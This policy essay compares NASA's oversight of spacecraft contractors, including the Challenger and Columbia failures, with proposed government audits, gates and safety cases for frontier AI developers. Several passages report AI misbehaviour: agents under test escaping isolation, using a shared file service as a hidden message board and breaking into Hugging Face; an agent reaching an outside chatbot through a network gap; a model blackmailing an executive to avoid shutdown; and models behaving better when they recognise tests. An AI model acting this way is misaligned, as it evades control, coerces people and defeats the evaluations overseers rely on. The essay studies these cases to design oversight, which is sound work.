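The US government's first testing agreements with frontier developers were memoranda that the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding.

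By the time CAISI signed up three more developers in May 2026, it had renegotiated these first agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new terms allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force that CAISI runs.

The agreements go further than NASA's early arrangement with Boeing by letting government staff give the companies feedback, but staff still cannot require a company to act on it. In its announcements, NIST describes access to models and information sharing but does not list any right to training records, incident logs or staff interviews. An agency that can only query a finished model has to infer how the company built it, much as NASA had to infer the cause of the 2022 thruster failures from limited flight data.

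Anthropic accepted wider duties in June 2026 to get the Commerce Department's export controls lifted. The rules for the rest of the industry are harder to determine. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare, called the result a de facto licensing system. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, that could end the kind of cooperation with Britain that the 2024 agreements envisaged.

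The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials are using the access they have. NASA's inspector general could compare the contract with what the agency had done, and so found that it had not used its simulator right. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for a framework they have never seen.

### Four levels of audit access

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much an outside audit can prove. Each level requires more access and time than the one below it.

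| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, past incidents, the company's safety case, and interviews with staff | Hidden training runs and problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
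| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of data centers | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

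When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, most outside evaluators had only the access that an ordinary customer has. A few early audits had reached the first level, including a review by the nonprofit evaluator METR of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which they thought could be practical by mid-2026. They thought the third and fourth levels, which were not yet feasible, might become so in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

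The first level would have been too weak for Starliner, because its auditors largely take the company's word for how it works. The second level is designed to catch careless work and gaps between a company's policies and its practice, which are closer to what went wrong at Boeing. At this level, auditors rerun some of the company's tests to check that it did them as described.

Cost is a minor obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost Anthropic about eight minutes of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The harder problems are finding enough qualified auditors, taking up the time of a company's busiest researchers, and persuading the company to reveal its secrets. Several of the paper's coauthors work for organizations that would carry out the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from the proposal. They acknowledge that auditors tend to go easy on the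 companies that hire them, and they wanted the field to develop other ways of paying for audits by the end of 2026.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

After Boeing's failed 2019 flight, which involved two coding errors and a loss of communications, NASA placed staff with the company's software team and added software audits. The next serious failures were in the propulsion system. Inspectors sent in response to one problem therefore need enough freedom to look for others.

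Leicht wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies permanently, with access to staff chat channels and logs and the right to question executives. They would also investigate incidents at the government's request. Leicht complains that when companies have invited evaluators in after an incident, they have had six days and then had to explain everything they were not allowed to do. A permanent team would already know the company's systems and could warn officials before a model's release, while the company is still making risky decisions about training.

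These evaluators would come from organizations such as METR, not from the government. Leicht gives several reasons:

- The government does not have enough experts of its own.
- If one department built up a team and then lost a fight over who controls AI policy, its expertise might go to waste, whereas an outside organization could work for whichever department won.
- Developers' safety teams already know and trust the evaluators, and would stop talking freely if officials joined the conversation.
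- Political officials should not sit inside private companies, as they do in much of China's industry.

The same trust could make evaluators reluctant to criticize the companies that host them. Leicht concedes this but thinks the problem is worse now, while companies can choose whether to let evaluators in. He thinks it would ease if the government required access. Leicht also suggests rotating staff and accepts that the government would have to oversee the evaluators.

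Leicht's method of getting started is more troubling. Congress seems unlikely to pass a law soon, so Leicht would have the White House tell the companies what it wants, and expects them to comply for fear of the consequences of refusing. Leicht admits that this is objectionable and probably not quite constitutional. It would also make access depend on whoever was in office. If those officials wanted a developer to loosen its restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, evaluators who reported only to them could do little about it.

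A law or a published contract would be safer. It could require evaluators to send serious findings to more than one agency and to Congress, and forbid companies to dismiss evaluators for reaching unwelcome conclusions. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI output on "institutional faith".

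### Trade secrets and security

NASA blacked out much of the technical section of the investigators' report on Boeing's Starliner, including most of the pictures of the capsule's systems, partly at Boeing's direction. NASA's engineers could still read the full version. An agency can let a company keep commercial details from the public without giving up its own right to see them, although other manufacturers then learn less from an accident.

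AI developers have more to lose from outside audits than Boeing did. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already lost research secrets to theft. Every auditor with access is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe, and an auditor who works for two rival companies might carry ideas between them, even by accident.

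Much of this risk is manageable because auditors rarely need to take anything away. They can work at the company's offices, or on locked-down computers it supplies, and query the model without moving its weights. Brundage and colleagues also borrow a practice from corporate mergers. Before a deal closes, a "clean team" may study a competitor's confidential records, but its members stay out of any decision where they could use what they learned.

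Evaluators also need to keep some material secret. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train the next model to pass them, and some government tests of weapons knowledge contain classified facts. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that hides data even from the machine's owner. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried an evaluation in which each side kept its material hidden from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

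Auditors' nationality could hinder access more than technical obstacles do. Export controls can treat showing technical information to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic covered even its own foreign employees, and similar rules could exclude many of the best-qualified auditors. An access agreement would need to specify in advance which auditors may see which information.

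A company could still use secrecy as an excuse to withhold data. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid, independent mediation when a developer and its auditors disagree about access. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it in their conclusions, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

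## Setting inspection points and tests that must be passed

A government that reads a company's records may find a mistake only after the company has built something on top of it. To catch some mistakes sooner, NASA set inspection points for the space shuttle, where work could not continue until a government inspector had checked it.

### What the shuttle inspectors checked

Technicians from the contractor, United Space Alliance, had to document each of the about 730,000 tasks involved in preparing a shuttle for its next flight. Engineers ranked the shuttle's parts by what would happen if they failed. The failure of a Criticality 1 part could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Criticality 1R parts were equally vital but had a backup, and the failure of a Criticality 2 part could end the mission. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, inspectors checked nearly every task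 in these categories, along with any system that could not be tested until the final preparations for launch.

NASA removed tens of thousands of government inspections after 1990. The Kennedy Space Center cut its inspection points by more than 80% after the 1996 contract took effect. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the shuttle's engines, boosters and fuel tanks, cut its own by about 35,000.

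| Inspections at Marshall | 1990 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the government | 49,000 | 13,700 | down 72% |
| By contractors | 821,000 | 461,000 | down 44% |

The board wanted NASA to restore some government inspections, but it also criticized the list of required inspections. It thought the original list had been well designed, but NASA did not routinely review it. By 2003 the list lacked many critical items and still included redundant or unnecessary inspections. Two years before Columbia's last flight, staff at Kennedy first asked for a final review of each main engine before it went to the hangar for installation. Managers repeatedly refused because they had too few inspectors, so the inspectors did an informal review instead. NASA tended to add inspections only after something had obviously gone wrong. For example, it increased its checks of the shuttle's wiring after a short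 circuit shut down two of Columbia's engine controllers in 1999.

The inspections that remained produced little information. Between October 2000 and March 2003, inspectors at Kennedy had 141,127 chances to reject work and recorded 20 rejections, about one in 7,000. The board did not believe the work was that good. Managers had told inspectors to help the contractor fix a problem instead of rejecting the work, which left no record that the problem had existed. Some parts stamped "ground test only" had flown in space.

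The board described these failings as unrelated to the Columbia accident and was warning about a future one. They therefore do not prove that fewer inspections caused the crash. NASA already knew that foam was falling off the tank.

### Routine checks and well-chosen ones

Routine inspections are good at catching slips, such as a wrong part or a missed step. They work best when people do the same job often enough for mistakes to form a pattern. The board pointed out that a shuttle technician might do a procedure three or four times a year, while an airline mechanic might do one dozens of times a week. It therefore doubted that quality standards meant for factories suited the shuttle.

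Routine inspections seldom catch bad assumptions. Inspectors could have approved the assembly of every Starliner thruster without noticing that Boeing's tests differed from real flight. Someone had to ask at the right moment how the tests compared with flight.

A government with few experts should therefore leave most routine checks to the company and assign its own people to a small number of decisions that are hard to reverse. NASA thought it was doing roughly this in the 1990s. The approach went wrong partly because the list of government checks was poor and the contractor's checks could not make up for it, and partly because inspectors had stopped writing down what they found. A short list of government checks needs regular review by people with the power to add items, and a record of every failure, including those the company fixes the same day.

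AI developers can automate much of the routine work. A company can run thousands of tests each time it changes a model or a safety filter, while no shuttle contractor could test a bolt that many times. The government would do its checks at gates, which are points in a model's development that the company may not pass until someone has accepted specified evidence.

### Human rating and the 1 in 270 limit

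The biggest approval a spacecraft needs from NASA is human-rating certification, a formal finding that it is safe enough to carry the agency's crews. Under requirements NASA issued in July 2003, program managers had to set a minimum probability of bringing people home safely across all of a program's planned missions combined. A program could meet that minimum with any combination of normal landings, aborted flights, safe havens and escape systems. The Columbia board suggested that a 99% chance of safe return might be acceptable for a single mission beyond Earth orbit. For a reusable craft flying to low Earth orbit 100 times or more, it expected something like 99.99% per flight.

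NASA later asked for much less than that from the companies that take crews to the space station. It allowed them at most a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission of up to 210 days, or about 99.63% safety. At exactly that rate, a program of 100 flights would have a 31% chance of losing at least one crew. The allowed risk was still much lower than that of the shuttle, which lost two crews in 135 flights.

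SpaceX's Crew Dragon barely met the limit, with NASA putting the risk of a mission killing the crew at 1 in 276 before the capsule first carried astronauts in May 2020. The capsule had made only one complete test flight without a crew, so NASA could not estimate the risk by counting failures. Instead, engineers listed the ways a mission could kill the crew, estimated the chance of each from component tests and the history of other spacecraft, and combined the results. GAO had complained in 2018 that NASA had no consistent approach to assessing this risk.

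A calculation like this covers only the dangers someone has thought of, so NASA also sets requirements that do not depend on it. Under the 2003 rules, a crew must be able to get out quickly before launch and must have a way to abort or escape during the climb to orbit. NASA left open whether the rules would apply to the shuttle, which had ejection seats for its two pilots only on its first four flights. NASA also requires that astronauts be able to take manual control of its crewed spacecraft, and it is now in a dispute with SpaceX over that requirement.

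### The lunar landers

NASA has hired two companies to build landers for Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon. It signed a fixed-price contract with SpaceX in 2021 for a version of Starship, and one with Blue Origin in 2023 for the Blue Moon lander. NASA had committed nearly $7 billion to the work by March 2026 and expects to spend more than $18 billion through fiscal 2030.

These contracts have held down costs better than most. The NASA inspector general's summary of a March 2026 audit, *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, reports cost increases of 6% for SpaceX and under 1% for Blue Origin. Both companies are behind schedule. The auditors also reminded NASA that it is ultimately responsible for the crew's safety, whoever builds the lander.

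NASA requires crews to have the option of manual control in every phase of flight. NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship will meet that requirement, and NASA's own tracking shows a worsening trend. The SpacePolicyOnline article *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes the auditors' concern that if the dispute continues until the critical design review, when engineers settle most of the design, automation might be the only way left to land unless NASA accepted more delay to make late changes. The auditors thought SpaceX might then ask for a waiver, a recorded decision to proceed although a requirement is not met, to stay on schedule. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had repeatedly waived a launch restriction over the booster seals.

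NASA has already given SpaceX a manual-control waiver for Crew Dragon. The company's software routinely lands its rocket boosters, so there is a reasonable case for trusting it. But SpaceX flew the cargo version of Dragon for years before carrying astronauts, and it will have no such record with a lunar Starship. The Moon also has no prepared landing pads. In 1969 Neil Armstrong took manual control of Apollo 11's lander to fly past a field of boulders. Starship is 171 feet tall and the Apollo lander was 23 feet, and the auditors fear Starship could tip over on the rough ground near the Moon's south pole.

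They also criticized the test flights. Engineers have a rule called "test like you fly", which means testing a vehicle in a form as close as possible to the one that will carry people. Each company will land once without a crew, but what it lands will differ from the real thing:

- SpaceX's original contract asked for only a "skeleton" of the vehicle, which did not have to take off again. NASA later required it to lift off and fire its engines, though not to reach orbit. Blue Origin's lander must reach orbit.
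- Neither test lander has to carry life-support equipment or airlocks, so NASA will not learn how lunar dust affects them.
- SpaceX can leave out the elevator that takes astronauts 115 feet down to the surface. If it failed on a real mission, a crew on the ground would have no other way back in.
- The test landers will weigh less than the real ones and need less propellant, so SpaceX and Blue Origin will not fully rehearse the refueling in space that both designs depend on.

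NASA officials told the auditors that they had left out life support after weighing risk, cost and schedule. Administrator Jared Isaacman has since added a test flight in Earth orbit, planned for 2027, before the first landing, planned for 2028. The test flight should uncover some problems, but it cannot reproduce lunar dust, slopes or the operation of an elevator on the Moon.

The small cost increases are therefore less reassuring than they look. The companies are delivering what NASA ordered at close to the agreed price, but NASA did not order a full rehearsal. Adding one now, two years before the deadline, would probably cost extra. NASA accepted the auditors' two recommendations on crew safety, which were to study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons and to update its analyses of how a crew might survive an emergency.

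### What 810 successful tests can prove

Suppose NASA wanted to prove by testing alone that a spacecraft met the 1 in 270 limit. If the chance of failure on each flight is p, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. NASA would need enough successes that a craft with a failure rate of 1 in 270 would have less than a 5% chance of matching them by luck:

(1 − 1/270)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(269/270) ≈ 808

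A shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 810 flights. If one flight failed, NASA would need about 1,280 in total.

At two flights a year, 810 flights would take four centuries. Crew Dragon's first 12 crewed missions, all successful, rule out only failure rates above about 22%, and one successful Moon landing would rule out almost none. NASA therefore has to rely on calculations, component tests and its engineers' judgment, and it matters a great deal that the rare full test resembles the mission.

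With enough computing power, an AI developer can run 810 copies of a model at the same time, so a test of 810 two-day tasks would take only two days. But a rate of 1 in 270 would be far too high for most serious failures, because a model that did a million tasks a day would fail about 3,700 times a day.

Astronauts have also agreed to take a risk, while most people whom an AI model might harm have not. Those people are more like the people under a rocket's flight path, for whom the Columbia board cited federal risk limits of one in a million. The comparison is imperfect because a launch limit applies to each person and a test result to each task, but it illustrates how quickly the amount of testing grows as the acceptable risk falls.

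| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 270 | about 810 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A large developer can run three million short trials. It is harder to make each trial an independent, random sample of real use, as the formula assumes. Eight hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than one trial. The formula also doesn't account for attackers, who don't choose their requests at random and keep trying until something works.

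Tests can also miss failures that arise from the scale and duration of a model's use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case. The company gave some employees a model trained to work for long periods, and they ran into new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. IT Brief UK reported that the company concluded tests are more useful when they reflect the environments and time spans of actual use.

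Large groups of agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, may do things that no single agent would. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If a danger comes from how agents interact, one run with 10,000 of them counts as one trial, however many tasks they perform. Agents have already interacted in dangerous ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were supposed to be separated from one another, but they had used a shared file service as a message board.

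A model may also recognize a test and behave better because of it. In June 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which its Claude Opus 4 model handled e-mail for an invented company and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the executive in 55% of runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that this was a test. The model's own reasoning determined how the runs were grouped, so the comparison does not prove that its belief caused the difference. A few months later OpenAI and the evaluators at Apollo Research provided better evidence. They altered how much models reasoned about being tested and found that more of this reasoning led to fewer covert actions. Developers have since replaced all these models, but there is little reason to think that stronger ones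 are worse at spotting a test.

If a model recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, only one trial in ten would reveal anything about its real behavior, and a tester would need about 8,100 trials instead of 810. If it recognized every test, no number of trials would be enough. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real work, and they can check afterward whether the model behaves the same way in use.

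### Three gates for one model

A government could require a developer to stop at three gates: before a large training run, before employees use the model in their ordinary work, and before public release. Each comes just before the model gains access to something new. The evidence and checkers below are one possible design, shown alongside OpenAI's practice as of November 2026.

| Gate | Evidence the developer would present | Outside checker | OpenAI's current practice |
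|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Results of smaller training runs, and proof that the training computers can contain the model | Government security testers who try to break in and out | Keeps training off the live internet and has teams of its own models try to escape |
| Before staff use | Long tests based on real work, including every failed run | Evaluators who work inside the company | Tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can spot unsafe actions |
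| Before release | Attacks on the safeguards, tests of weapons knowledge, and alerts from staff use | CAISI, with classified tests | Runs further tests and has outsiders test its most capable models |

OpenAI described its system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI acknowledged that these reviews slow its releases. It delayed some, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards.

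A gate is needed before training because a model may be dangerous long before anyone outside the lab can use it. OpenAI does not yet trust its methods for shaping a model's behavior to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company in effect set up such a gate in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a hold on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial, error and reward. The company said it would first use smaller runs to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", according to the announcement as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

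A model changes during training, so one check at the start is not enough. On September 20, an agent working on a training exercise found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The government should therefore require a model to pass a new check at agreed points, such as when its test score or computing power passes a set level, and after any escape.

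An OpenAI model first gets access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems when employees start using it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The inspection point before staff use is still the easiest one to overlook, because nothing appears to happen when employees start using a new tool. OpenAI's tests include attempts to make the model get around security limits and replays of earlier work that employees did with Codex, its programming assistant. The replays are a sensible way to make testing more realistic, but they cannot cover jobs that employees have never given a model before.

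Before a public release, the company should have weeks of evidence from staff use. OpenAI reviews the alerts its monitors raised during that time, publishes the main test results, and brings in outside testers for its strongest models. The inspection before release matters most for a company that lets people download its model, because nobody can take the copies back.

### Safety cases

Inspectors need to know what all the evidence at a checkpoint is supposed to prove. In aviation and nuclear power, companies often explain this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

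A safety case for letting employees use a model might begin with the claim that it can edit the company's code without causing serious harm. The developer could support this by arguing that the model cannot carry out certain attacks, that access limits would stop it if it tried, and that monitors would alert someone in time to act. Each argument would need its own evidence. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest argument, for instance by asking whether the monitors had ever caught a model that was trying to avoid them.

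OpenAI proposed something close to this on September 28 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

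Even an established industry can write a bad safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had led the work on the Nimrod's safety case, which was finished the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people involved had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe.

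NASA sets the requirements and decides whether its contractors have met them, whereas OpenAI does both jobs itself. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested model delays.

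OpenAI's thresholds also differ from the 1 in 270 limit because they describe what a model can do. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At that level, OpenAI must use stronger safeguards, but a regulator would also want to know how often those safeguards fail and what rate is acceptable. Setting an acceptable rate would be much harder for AI than for spacecraft, because nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might cause harm. It would be more practical to start with narrow failures that testers can count, such as a model sending confidential data outside the company.

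OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers.

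In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) outline a government process that resembles NASA's. A developer would register its model, receive a risk tier, submit a plan and then undergo review and inspection. Government testers would also try to break into its systems, and a company that failed could have to suspend operations. The process is meant to prevent theft and misuse, but the same steps could apply to a model's behavior.

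Mitch and colleagues also consider enforcing such rules only on companies that want to sell AI to federal agencies. This would need no new law but would miss any developer that gave up that business. OpenAI's delays show why a developer might be tempted to do so, since a company that waits for better evidence gives its competitors time to catch up. Mitch and colleagues expect a law covering every high-risk developer to produce the most compliance, but also to cost the industry the most.

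## Making the go-ahead decision when engineers object

A project can pass its formal reviews while some of its engineers still think it should wait. Someone then has to weigh their objections, often within hours and without the data needed to settle them. NASA's managers did this badly on the night before they launched the space shuttle Challenger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed that night from the participants' testimony.

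### The joint that opened

Workers built each of the shuttle's two boosters by stacking steel segments full of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and putty shielded them from the burning gas. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that ignition pressure would close the joint more tightly. In a 1977 test, the joint bent open instead.

At this stage Thiokol did not think the problem mattered much, but NASA's engineers were worried. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable", and two more Marshall memos raised the same problem. The commission found no reply to either memo and no sign that Thiokol had received them.

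On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas burned away 0.053 inches of an O-ring, though the design did not allow for any damage. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the second O-ring might not work as a backup and moved the joint into its most critical category. The shuttle's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Glynn Lunney, who managed the program then, testified that he had still expected a working backup except in extreme cases.

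Thiokol and NASA then calculated how much O-ring damage they could accept. They put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a test O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, an O-ring in another joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, so only the backup O-ring held the gas in.

Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", which was supposed to keep the shuttle on the ground until NASA solved the problem or explained why it was safe to fly. He waived it for each of the next six flights. NASA's rules required him to report the constraint to the program's senior managers, who apparently never heard of it.

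One safety check increased the risk of joint damage. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joint, and NASA raised the air pressure to make the test more reliable. The air also blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the O-rings. As NASA raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Managers at Thiokol and NASA knew about the link and kept the higher pressure.

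The coldest launch so far, at an O-ring temperature of 53°F in January 1985, had left thick black soot between two sets of O-rings. Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. In flight, a seal had well under a second to work. At 100°F the rubber never lost contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the test ended.

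Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president that July of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, but its members complained that the company gave it too little help. In October one of them, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" By then, Thiokol and Marshall had told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying while they looked for a fix. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system. The engineer Brian Russell told the commission that he had recommended this because he was asked to.

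### The night of January 27, 1986

NASA approved each launch through a readiness review, a series of meetings that started with the contractors. Each contractor certified in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready, and then NASA's project managers, program manager and headquarters endorsed the claim in turn. Challenger's review ended on January 15. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, signed for the boosters, and none of the paperwork mentioned the O-rings.

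High winds stopped a launch attempt on January 27, and forecasters expected temperatures in the 20s the next morning. A Marshall manager asked Thiokol whether the cold was a concern. Thiokol's engineers in Utah said it was, and the two sides arranged a conference call.

On the main call, which began at about 8:45 p.m., Boisjoly compared using a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature in the flight record, and Kilminster backed him.

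Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, that Thiokol was inventing one the night before a launch, and that a limit of 53°F might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by some of Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but Thiokol stayed off the line for about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for waiting and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that an O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as one had on the worst flight so far and still seal,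 and that the backup would seal if the first ring did not.

At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center, kept arguing with the NASA managers in the room. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had launched a motor outside its tested range. They said it was not his concern and that they would pass on his views.

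About half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager. They told him that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the used boosters, but said nothing about the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it, but he had no formal part in the launch decision. Aldrich testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections. So did the launch director, the head of the Kennedy center and Jesse Moore, who had the final say at headquarters.

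Challenger launched at 11:38 a.m. with its O-rings at about 31°F. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the seven astronauts died.

### What Thiokol's engineers could show

The case for delaying the launch was weaker at the time than it looks now. The engineers could not estimate how likely a failure was, and Boisjoly admitted on the call that he had no more data. Soot had leaked past an O-ring on another flight even at 75°F. Thiokol had also told NASA a year earlier that a repeat of the cold-weather damage would be acceptable.

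Better evidence was available, but nobody had assembled it. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. When the commission added the flights with no damage, it found that all four flights at 63°F or colder had damage in these joints, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer.

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been:

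C(20,3) ÷ C(24,7) = 1,140 ÷ 346,104, or about 1 in 300

C(24,7) is the number of ways to pick seven flights from 24, and C(20,3) is the number of those that include the four coldest. Comparing the two slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results. The result is still a strong hint, and an engineer could have worked it out in an afternoon.

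### Who had to prove what

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He noticed the change only days later. Boisjoly described the same reversal. Physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail anyway. Five of the six joints of this kind held, so that prediction would have been wrong about most of them.

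The next morning, Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiters, said it could not assure NASA that ice on the launch tower was harmless, and NASA treated that as permission to continue. The commission thought Rockwell's advice was ambiguous, but criticized NASA for seeming to want proof that launching was unsafe.

Dividing the work between a company and a government agency should have produced two independent judgments on whether to launch Challenger, but each side relied on the other's. At Marshall, Hardy would not overrule Thiokol, so he relied on its recommendation. At Thiokol, Marshall's confidence shook Lund and made him wonder what he had missed. Kilminster's signature reassured Marshall's director, but Thiokol's managers had agreed to recommend launch only after Marshall challenged them.

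The contract also mattered, because the people questioning Thiokol's advice were its customers. Boisjoly had warned the previous July that NASA might give the work to a competitor. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him, and Mulloy pointed out that Thiokol had asked for the private discussion. Both had reasons to say so, and a supplier that already knows what its customer wants to hear can change its advice without being threatened.

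### Pressure or habit

The Rogers Commission mainly blamed pressure and poor communication. Its recommendations described "relentless pressure" to launch more often, and it faulted Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems among themselves. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which ran its own investigation in 1986, put more weight on years of poor technical decisions by people who knew about the joint.

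The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996, explains the launch by "the normalization of deviance", the process by which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal. Her *NASA Cultures* describes how engineers examined the first damaged O-ring, calculated that the joint could tolerate more damage, and flew again, which set a precedent for the next decision. Flights with no damage came in between, so the warnings were mixed, and eventually damage was so common that it seemed to confirm the engineers' predictions. Managers under schedule pressure followed the procedures and took this as evidence that they were being safe.

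Several facts fit Vaughan's account better than the view that managers knowingly risked lives. Marshall itself raised the question of the cold. Hardy said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy told Aldrich about the recovery ships because a written launch rule covered the weather there, and did not mention the O-rings partly because no written rule covered them. Weeks after the accident, he still maintained that the O-rings had been a matter for his own level of management.

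Other facts don't fit Vaughan's explanation well. Mulloy did not follow the rule about reporting launch constraints. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, had advised Reinartz that evening to alert Aldrich, and Reinartz chose not to. Boisjoly, Ebeling and Ray had not come to see the damage as normal. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. In his view, the engineers saw the danger and their bosses overruled them.

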